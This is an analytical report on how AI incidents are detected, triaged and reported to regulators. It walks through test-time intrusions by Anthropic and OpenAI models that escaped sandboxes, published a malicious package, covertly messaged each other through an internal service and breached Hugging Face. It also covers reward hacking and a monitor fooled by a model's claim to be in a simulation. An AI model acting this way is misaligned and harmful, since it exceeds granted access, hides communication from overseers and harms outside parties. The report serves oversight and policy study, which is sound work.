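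A doubled risk is a modest signal, though. Sheahan gives neither the underlying rate of violations nor the share of conversations that sour. If 5% of conversations soured, for example, a search confined to them could find only about a tenth of all violations. The method is also badly suited to finding failures that people enjoy, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy.

Some incidents were found by luck. The judges found a conversation in which ChatGPT had helped polish a message asking someone for a gift card, possibly as part of a romance scam. They picked it out because the message described its sender as distressed, and they took this to mean that the user was upset. They might have missed the conversation if the message had been more cheerful.

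Some evidence suggests that the judges are competent. They reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 from conversations alone, and more capable judges agreed more closely with human experts about severity. But OpenAI measured this agreement on a test set with an unusually high share of problem cases, so the result does not show how many false alarms the judges raise in ordinary traffic. The judges also review only conversations from users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and only after those conversations have happened.

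### What staff notice

Staff can notice a problem before release. A February 2026 risk report from Anthropic lists "informal monitoring in the course of ordinary internal usage" among its safeguards, along with automated monitoring and reports from outside users. People can also notice oddities that nobody has built a detector for. That same month, Anthropic noticed its Mythos Preview model addressing notes to "the reviewer" during training, in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic took this as a sign of reward hacking, undid three days of training and changed the tasks.

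Few public accounts of staff reports exist, so it is hard to judge how often they work. Vague reports are easy to overrule, as with the GPT-4o testers who felt that the model was slightly off. Staff can also miss faults because they use different software from customers, as Anthropic's staff did with Claude Code in spring 2026.

### Anthropic's search of old transcripts

A company can also find incidents by reviewing its existing records. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began to check whether anything similar had happened in its own cybersecurity tests. It found signs of unexpected internet access that day and stopped the tests, and by the next day it had identified three intrusions. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our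 cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

All the intrusions happened in testing, in environments built by an outside company called Irregular, and without the safeguards that customers' models have. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Their prompts said that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. A fourth case came to light later:

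- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and obtained several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
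- In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abort the task but could not, then broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

The earliest of the first three incidents dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic says monitoring the test logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, after the tests were over.

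The January case took about seven months to find. Anthropic says in its later assessment that it had wanted to disclose quickly and had relied on a search by an AI agent. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and had been in talks to review the incidents.

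The first search therefore found three of the four incidents now known. Its recall, the share of real incidents that a search finds, was at most 75%, because any undiscovered incident would lower it. Four cases are too few for a good estimate, since a search with a true recall between about 20% and 99% could plausibly have found three of them.

The agent missed the January transcript because the search had overlooked the set containing it. The figure of 141,006 therefore covers only what Anthropic found to review, which was less than it should have reviewed. An agent that judged transcripts more accurately would still have missed this one, but a complete inventory of test runs, checked against the billing or network records, might have revealed the gap.

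Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. At one minute each, reviewing these would take a person more than 70 years of full-time work, so Claude reviewed them. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This result does not show how many less severe incidents there were.

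The rescan makes it less likely that another large intrusion went undetected, but it does not reliably measure recall, the share of incidents the search finds, because Anthropic already knew about the four incidents when it designed the search. If recall were 80%, finding four incidents would suggest that the search had missed about one. Anthropic could measure recall better by having a separate team plant realistic incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

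Another Anthropic experiment gives a reason for caution about using models as readers. The company replayed the three incidents it had disclosed in July through several monitors. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but it had built them in response to these incidents. An offline monitor designed mainly to catch sabotage would have flagged two of the three but would probably have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted that model's mistaken claim to be in a simulation. The rescan did find that case, however.

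### Outsiders

The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed these intrusions. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour, but Anthropic did not learn of the attack until its own review in July. Outsiders can see the effects of an incident without knowing which company's model caused them, and the developer may have the transcript but never read it.

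Some outsiders have traced incidents to a company's AI agents. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) mentions about 18,000 posts on a German wiki that independent researchers traced to OpenAI's agents. Reuters later reported, citing six independent investigators, that the agents had used ten more websites to communicate during testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. The wiki posts were easier to trace because they were public and the agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. An agent that quietly copied a private database would have left much less evidence for outside investigators.

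Gregory Allen, a former official at the US Defense Department's AI centre, told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson that Anthropic "found these hacks because they started looking for them" and that nobody knows how widespread such hacking is. Jake Williams, a former hacker for the National Security Agency, called it negligence that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had initially detected the intrusions itself. He is right to criticise the missing monitoring, but a company that searches its records and publishes the results will look worse than one that never checks, so counts of disclosed incidents are a poor way to compare developers.

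### Privacy and how long records last

Most of these methods require somebody to keep and read records, and customers often have good reasons to object, since their conversations may contain medical details, trade secrets or legal advice. Some businesses therefore pay for or negotiate zero data retention, under which the developer does not store their requests. OpenAI's monitor can still stop an agent working for such a customer, but the alert may not explain why, and the customer then has to use its own logs to work out what went wrong.

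Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, including for customers who now have zero retention. According to the blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic argues that some misuse is visible only across many requests that are each harmless alone. The company says it caught several attacks on customers, made with stolen accounts or keys, only by looking across requests over time. The blog calls this a standard security argument but says heavily regulated customers may leave.

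A 30-day retention period is long enough to connect the requests in a campaign that lasts a week or two, but much too short for the kind of search that found the January intrusion. That search was possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts of its own tests. If that run had been a customer's session under a 30-day rule, the transcript would have been deleted by early March, about five months before anyone looked for it.

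## How severity is judged and who is told inside the company

When somebody finds a possible incident, the company has to decide how serious it is, who needs to know and whether to stop the system. This quick sorting, which hospitals call triage, often has to happen before anyone understands the event, and a mistake can undo the benefit of detecting it. People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

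### What responders need to establish

Responders usually start judging severity by the harm already done, such as the number of records leaked or hours a service was down. This works for a case like the PocketOS deletion, where the loss was complete before anyone could react, but it works badly early in an incident, when the measured harm is often still zero.

People judging an incident's severity also have to estimate what harm could still happen. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into an exposed Moltbook database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The harm done rated 2 to 3 on a five-point scale, but the potential harm if somebody else had exploited the same opening rated 4 to 5.

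Inside a company, new behaviour is a good reason to call in more people, because whoever wrote the on-call instructions probably did not have this problem in mind. Gomez and colleagues left novelty out of their criteria because it is not enough by itself to make an incident serious, but they designed those criteria for deciding whether an incident needs international coordination.

An ongoing incident needs a faster decision than one that is over, particularly if it involves agents. At Hugging Face, agents went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours, according to OpenAI's technical report. Staff who wait until the next working day could miss most of an intrusion like that.

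Someone needs the authority to stop the run. If the person who sees an alert at night can only recommend a stop, waiting for a manager adds to the delay. The decision also depends on costs. For example, if a breach would cost a hundred times as much as a day's pause, pausing is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 1% chance of preventing the breach. On-call staff rarely know these numbers, so the company has to choose a threshold in advance.

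### Harm scales and warning signs

On a scale based on harm done, an incident becomes more severe only as the damage grows. The advantages are that two people can usually agree on whether a service was down for six hours, and that few false alarms reach executives. The thresholds don't have to be extreme. Gomez and colleagues note that the European Union's rules for financial firms use measures such as more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption or a loss of more than €100,000.

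The main weakness of judging severity by harm is that a developer often cannot see the harm. If a model helps somebody make a weapon, the developer may have the transcript, but any injuries happen elsewhere and later. Under California's law, unauthorised copying of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A company that used the same test internally could have its most dangerous model stolen without the theft qualifying for escalation.

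Gomez and colleagues propose criteria that sort incidents into three groups: escalate, alert and discard. Severe harm that crosses borders still leads to escalation, but an incident can also move up before severe harm occurs:

- Three kinds of event lead to immediate escalation whatever the harm: a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the copying of weights, and loss of the developer's control. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report smallpox however few cases they have.
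- Responders assess small incidents together if they share a root cause.
- A near miss leads to an alert if it reveals a weakness that affects other systems or countries.

The researchers applied these criteria to ten incidents and classed five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. Grouping mattered most for the sexualised images that Grok's users made of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might rate only 2 or 3, but the researchers escalated the images as a group. They evidently relied partly on their own judgement, because the images did not reach level 4 in any category of harm under the scale's written descriptions.

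In one of the discarded cases, OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. The case fell outside the criteria because AI had not caused the shooting. A company that wants to learn from its triage mistakes would need to record them separately.

Some harms also have no beginning or end. Among hundreds of millions of chatbot users, some are always in crisis, so ongoing harm can't be the trigger for escalation. Gomez and colleagues suggest escalating when the rate or severity of harm rises unusually, much as banks expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance.

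Counting warning signs takes up more of people's attention, and most flags are false when incidents are rare. Gomez and colleagues therefore reserve immediate escalation for cases where there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the risk and the resulting harm. The threshold for telling a colleague in the same company can be much lower, since a needless message takes only a few minutes.

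### OpenAI's process before the intrusion

By late May 2026, OpenAI had a written AI Safety Incident Response Plan, described in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Under the plan, staff decide whether an event is a safety incident, set its severity and notify the appropriate teams. Warnings can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. The framework's description does not list severity levels or specify who may stop a run. OpenAI also had a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents, and an agent that breaks into its developer's own servers could plausibly fall under either.

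AI News reports that OpenAI already had a monitor on its internal coding agents that gave each interaction a severity level within 30 minutes of its completion and alerted safety and security staff to possible anomalies. But OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it was not running its monitors of the models' reasoning on the tests that led to the intrusion.

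*Incident 1604* in the AI Incident Database dates the incident to 11 July, the date of the harm. An automatically generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), classifies it by the damage to Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI could have prevented that damage only by deciding differently before 11 July. The table's third column shows how long OpenAI had to do so, and the last column shows how long it took to connect its agents with the intrusion.

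| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI | Days to the break-in (11 July) | Days to the link (20 July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw agents' notes and disallowed internet access | 46 | 55 |
| 27 June | On-call staff advised that stopping was not required | 14 | 23 |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken over an internal service | 6 | 15 |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed | 4 | 13 |
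| 19 July | A new alert led to a wider investigation | – | 1 |

Almost everything known about the earlier decisions comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. They therefore did not check OpenAI's account of May and June.

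Because the pattern is easy to see afterwards, it is fairer to judge each decision by what a rule would have required given only what the staff knew at the time, and by how often that rule would have stopped harmless work.

### The notes in May

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a file it could not reach. It left a note asking other agents for the file on an internal service that supplied them with software packages. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials, so they could write there without breaking in. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to get onto the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and several cases of disallowed internet access.

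In its technical report, OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom the team told or whether it gave the event a severity level. Agents were still using the board in June.

Carrying on was defensible on a harm-based scale, since the team had apparently seen no damage. On 26 May, however, agents had misused outsiders' accounts by creating a repository on Hugging Face with users' exposed credentials. OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July intrusion, and it is unclear whether anyone knew about the misuse at the time.

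A rule that counted warning signs would have required the team at least to tell security staff that agents were online against their developer's settings. In May, reasonable people could have disagreed about whether this also counted as a loss of control and so met the criterion for immediate escalation. Once told, security staff might have withdrawn the shared credentials, as they did in July, and closed the board six weeks earlier.

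Stopping all training would have been harder to justify, because a rule that required it for every equally odd observation might have halted training most of the time. The first note was a request for a missing file, and OpenAI has not published how many such observations turned out to be unimportant.

### The alert on 27 June

By June, agents were also using the board during ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can build working attacks on software. Some safeguards were off during the test. On 26 June, agents taking the test obtained administrator credentials for the package service. The next day, a security tool alerted staff to scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required.

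Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats both the May observation and the June alert as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, but the two failures seem to have been different. The May observation did not lead to an effective response. In June, responders investigated the alert, worked out much of what was happening, and let the test continue.

The on-call staff's judgement is partly understandable, because scanning is less surprising in a test that asks agents to attack software than on an office network. They had probably not found the administrator access yet either, since OpenAI lists the evidence for it only among the findings of 5 July. But they knew that agents in separate runs were exchanging messages and using a shared service to reach other systems, neither of which was part of the test.

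A rule to stop for every scan would probably have interrupted security tests constantly. A narrower rule, to pause whenever agents communicate across runs or leave their assigned target, would have stopped this test. The rule OpenAI has since adopted for its most severe alerts might also have stopped it. Responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June alert was real, so the test would have been paused under this rule if responders had rated the alert severe enough.

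A pause might have helped responders find the administrator access up to eight days sooner. It would not have guaranteed a better outcome, because agents later got out through a different weakness that nobody at OpenAI knew about.

### The outage and the restart

The agents kept control of the package service for another week, until their heavy use brought it down late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs of an administrator-level takeover. They took the service offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of 6 July they had blocked the known routes and told the software's developer, JFrog, about the flaw. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and a few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

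OpenAI closed the hole but then restarted the kind of test that had produced the intruders. Its response would have been quick and competent against a human intruder, who loses access once the hole is closed.

OpenAI admits that during the third event, the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response", even though a team had seen the board in May and responders had described it on 27 June. OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August that differ slightly on how much blame it accepts. It writes in the technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the shorter account that they "should have".

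A rule about patterns, such as the grouping criterion of Gomez and colleagues, would have helped most at this point. It would have required the responders to look for earlier incidents with the same root cause, and they could have found two involving the same service in the previous six weeks. Those incidents would have suggested a problem that repairing the server could not fix. But the rule works only if teams record what they see where others can search, and the May observation may never have been recorded that way.

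Before anyone restarted the tests, OpenAI could also have required an explanation of why the agents had behaved this way, as well as how they got in. The restart is the hardest of the decisions to justify. The evidence was much better than in May or June, and since the tests were already down, waiting another week would only have delayed results by a week. Still, anyone who checked at the time had some reason to think the repair had worked, because three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July.

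Executives had received a broader warning earlier. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times report, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the intrusion because they were worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time. An OpenAI spokesman told the newspaper that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

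These emails were not about a particular run, so responders could not have ranked them on a severity scale. But they suggest that better escalation might not have been enough, because executives who had heard about weak monitoring chose to keep to the schedule.

### From the intrusion to the disclosure

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one, and took production credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. They also got into a customer's application on the cloud service Modal and a user's account on another service. They took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well, though OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or products.

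No one at OpenAI knew about the intrusion while it was happening. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company improved its monitors with knowledge of the incident. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the alert of 27 June did not prevent the breach two weeks later.

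Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous system of AI agents. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. By then, some people at OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over an internal service less than two weeks before, but the company had not yet connected the two events. The connection was harder to see at the time than in retrospect, because many organisations run agents and OpenAI had just repaired the weakness it knew about.

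Still, it would have taken little effort to follow a standing rule to search the company's own test records after any public report of an attack by agents. Anthropic searched its records and found the first signs of trouble within a day. A search at OpenAI on 16 July would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, but it might have protected OpenAI's own network, which the agents were still attacking.

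The decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a security tool flagged unusual activity connected with the package service. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 of the company's stored secrets, such as keys and passwords. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert, according to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report. If they had applied the 30-minute rule from the time of the alert, they would have ordered a pause about two hours before the agents read the secrets. The order might still have taken time to carry out, because OpenAI was only later developing tools to halt a given kind of test company-wide.

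On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response and come across the address of OpenAI's package service. OpenAI disclosed its models' role the next day.

The model that had done most of the damage kept running after the test was stopped. Staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving its family of internal models, and two days later OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model itself. On 29 July staff found another version from the same family still running with a little traffic, and shut that down too. The authority to stop a model is therefore of limited use without a complete list of where its versions are running.

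## Reporting an incident to the authorities

A developer may have to report an incident to a government. In November 2025, Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions with reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. New York has since adopted its own. The rules differ widely in what triggers a report, and most depend more on the harm done than on how the model behaved. The table compares the five sets of rules as of December 2026.

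| Rules | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | First report due | Maximum penalty | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities or the EU's AI Office | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread infringements | Set by each country; €15 million or 3% of turnover for systems the AI Office supervises | Formally, but it may cover no systems yet |
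| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the AI Office | The same harms; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Act: "without undue delay"; Code: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Yes |
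| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models, to the state | Close to California's | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | From 1 January 2027 |
| China, generative AI measures of 2023 | Providers of generative AI services, to the competent authorities | Illegal content | Promptly | Warnings, suspension of the service, penalties under other laws | Yes |

### High-risk systems in the European Union

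Article 73 of the AI Act applies to systems used for purposes the Act classes as high-risk, such as sorting job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The limits of 15, 10 and 2 days run from the moment the provider becomes aware of the incident, so it can't wait until it has finished investigating to report. It may send an incomplete report first and a full one later. It must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later investigation of the causes. The authorities have seven days to act on a report.

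The reporting period can also start with the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to the law firm Freshfields, a deployer that can't reach the provider within 24 hours takes on the provider's duties under the Commission's draft guidance. The reporting duty is narrower in sectors that already have equivalent rules. For example, operators of critical infrastructure would report only violations of fundamental rights under Article 73 and everything else under their sector's rules, according to another firm, Latham & Watkins.

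In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the AI Act's high-risk rules. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73, which covers incident reporting, is in Chapter IX, so it kept its original date of 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, accordingly treats incident reporting as applicable from that day for AI in regulated products.

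But the deferred sections include most of Article 6, which defines high-risk systems. The Omnibus also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when Chapter III starts to apply, unless their design changes significantly from then on. A provider could therefore argue that the reporting duty is in force but does not yet cover any system. This seems the stronger reading, though a court could decide otherwise.

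The Omnibus also changes who receives some reports. If one company makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, any Article 73 report generally goes to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, instead of national authorities. The AI Office can fine such a company for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, including Article 73.

### General-purpose models in the European Union

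For the events of 2026, the more important EU duty is in Article 55, which applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is in this category. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that providers of these models must track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay. The draft guidance on Article 73 does not help them, because it explicitly excludes general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025).

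The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives "undue delay" a number of days. The Code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. A company that hasn't signed still has the duty under Article 55 and has to show in some other way that it complies. Signatories send a first report within:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights
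- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law

These periods start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the evidence of the model's role, the company's response and, once known, the root cause. The Commission has published a template for these reports, and the law firm act legal notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

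Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office used its new powers on 29 August, when it sent developers binding requests for information. Some of the requests covered safety, security and how companies monitor their models after release. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate a model itself.

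### California, New York and Washington

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single event
- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in harm
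- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

All of these except the last require actual harm, and the last excludes behaviour in tests designed to elicit it. The report is short and covers the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The state's public-records law does not cover these reports, so journalists can't obtain them by request.

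New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers modelled the final version on California's law but shortened the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours. That period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, whereas California's starts when the developer discovers one. A company that spent three weeks deciding whether an event qualified could therefore miss California's deadline before New York's 72 hours had started.

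The penalties differ far more than the deadlines. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, a 3% fine is €600 million, while California can fine it at most $1 million for one unreported incident. If the company expects a report to cost it more than $1 million in lost business or lawsuits, California's fine alone won't persuade it to file.

The federal agencies' practices of October 2026 include a reporting phase but are voluntary. A developer outside California and New York may therefore have no duty under US law to report an AI incident as such, although older laws on data breaches, medical devices or vehicles may still apply.

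### China

China's reporting requirement depends on the content a model produces. According to Wei and Heim's summary, its rules of August 2023 require providers of generative AI services to report "illegal content" to the government and to give users a way to report problems. Providers must also stop generating the content, remove it and correct the model. The rules would not require a report if an agent deleted a customer's database without producing any forbidden text.

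Separate Chinese rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set some of the shortest reporting deadlines anywhere. A network operator has four hours to report a relatively major incident, and an operator of critical infrastructure has one hour. But the duty to report falls on the organisation whose network is affected. If a Chinese developer's AI agents broke into another company's network, that company would have to report the break-in, and the developer might have to report only the damage to its own network.

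### A death linked to a chatbot

Suppose a man kills himself after months of conversation with a publicly available chatbot whose safeguards were on, and his family sues the developer five months later.

Article 73 would not apply even if the high-risk rules were fully in force, because ordinary conversation is not a high-risk use. Article 55 probably would apply. The EU's definition of a serious incident, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, covers a death that a system "directly or indirectly" leads to. Under the Code, a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough. The developer would have 10 days to report after learning that its model was involved. If it learned this from the lawsuit, it could report more than five months after the death and still be on time.

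The word "indirectly" is hard to apply to a chatbot with many users. Many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal intent, and some of them will die by suicide in any year regardless of what the chatbot wrote. OpenAI will not hear of most of these deaths. It can judge whether a link between the chatbot and a death is likely only by reading the conversation, which it may no longer have.

California's SB 53 would not require the developer to report the death, because one death is far below the law's catastrophic threshold and a chatbot that gives a dangerous answer is not out of its developer's control in any ordinary sense. The family could still report it through the law's public channel. A separate Californian law on companion chatbots, SB 243, will require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but not to report individual cases. New York's law, like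 SB 53, would probably not require a report. Under China's 2023 rules, the developer would have to report only if the conversation contained illegal content.

### An intrusion during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test with some safeguards turned off. Under the Code, this looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion on 20 July, so its five-day reporting period would have ended on 25 July. The company notified the EU.

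OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the incident. Article 2(8) of the Act, which the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) reproduces, exempts research, testing and development of a model before the company places it on the market, and the model that did most of the damage was an internal one. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the incident involved Hugging Face's real servers. However, the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody at OpenAI planned this. An argument in favor of a duty to report is that the Code commits its signatories to managing serious risks throughout a model's life, including its development.

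Another difficulty is that the Act's own definition does not include the Code's category of cybersecurity breaches. A company that had not signed the Code could argue that stolen credentials and copied code are not "serious harm to property". *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

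When the reporting period began is also debatable. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. If that takeover was itself a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report was due on 10 July, the day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Officials in Brussels could hardly have prevented the break-in with a day's notice.

California's officials judged that the intrusion fell below their reporting threshold. "Loss of control" describes the event well, but that category requires death or injury, and nobody was physically hurt. The deception category is less clear-cut. The exclusion for tests that elicit deception might not apply, because this test was designed to measure hacking. The agents also used a service for software packages to get around limits on their internet access. It is harder to show that they deceived OpenAI in doing so, or that the episode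 materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. California's reporting deadline would have been 4 August if the intrusion had qualified, and New York's would have been 23 July if its law had been in force.

Hugging Face may also have had a duty to report the incident. European data protection law gives an organisation 72 hours to report a breach of personal data that is likely to put people at risk. Such a report covers the stolen data, but the victim often can't provide any information about the model that took it.

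### Posts on an abandoned website

OpenAI's agents also used a German wiki as a message board, from 11 May to 2 July 2026. This is the hardest of the three events to fit under any rule. Nobody died, no infrastructure failed, and filling an abandoned wiki with notes is hard to call serious harm to property. Some agents tried to exploit security flaws in the site, which is closer to the Code's category of cybersecurity breaches, but calling the event "serious" would still be an exaggeration. In California, attempts to get around restrictions might fall under the deception category if they also showed a higher catastrophic risk. China's 2023 rules would apply only if the notes contained illegal content.

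OpenAI reported it to the Commission anyway. A spokesman confirmed this on 7 September but would not say when the report had arrived, according to EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web*. Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported the posts when it learned of them or only after independent researchers had found them. The next day, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), a post on a consultancy's blog, argued that the Act may not have required a report.

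The posts may nevertheless have been the most useful of the three events to hear about early. They showed agents from separate runs exchanging messages outside their developer's systems, weeks before agents that communicated in a similar way broke into Hugging Face. A reporting trigger based on harm does not distinguish harmless events that are warning signs from those that are merely odd.

### What companies have reported so far

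OpenAI has filed at least two reports with the EU, one on the Hugging Face intrusion and one on the wiki, but little else about them is public. It filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" incident, as a Commission spokesman confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (September 2026). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it must be reported, so the missing report is not necessarily a violation.

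Companies have an incentive to report when in doubt, because an unnecessary report does them little harm and a missing one could bring a fine. But if OpenAI reports a wiki full of notes and not the RubyGems incident, the number of reports will depend on its lawyers' judgement as well as the number of incidents. The Commission could reduce this problem by publishing examples of incidents involving general-purpose models that do and don't have to be reported.

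California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries of reported incidents from January 2027. If the Hugging Face intrusion was below the reporting threshold, the first summary may contain very few incidents, and a low number would not be evidence that little happened.

### Wei and Heim's seven design choices

The gaps in these laws come largely from decisions about what a reporting system is for. Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, healthcare and pesticides, and described each system by seven choices:

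- the goal: learning how to prevent incidents, or holding somebody accountable for them
- who submits reports and who receives them
- the type of incident: safety, security or rights
- how far the risk has to have developed: a hazard, a situation, a near miss or actual harm
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- whether the reporter's identity is open, confidential or anonymous
- what the recipient does afterwards: share the information, publish it, audit the company or take regulatory action

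The goal of a reporting system influences most of its other design choices. A regulator needs candid reports about small mistakes if it wants to learn, and the power to punish if it wants accountability. People who expect punishment are less candid, so few systems pursue both goals, and Wei and Heim suggest that a government may need more than one system.

The best evidence for voluntary reporting comes from aviation. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than 2 million reports since 1975. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the system and removes names from the reports. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined a similar system, also run by NASA. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would behave more like airlines than railways, because developers compete hard,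 have been reluctant to share technical details, and lack the labour unions that help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes.

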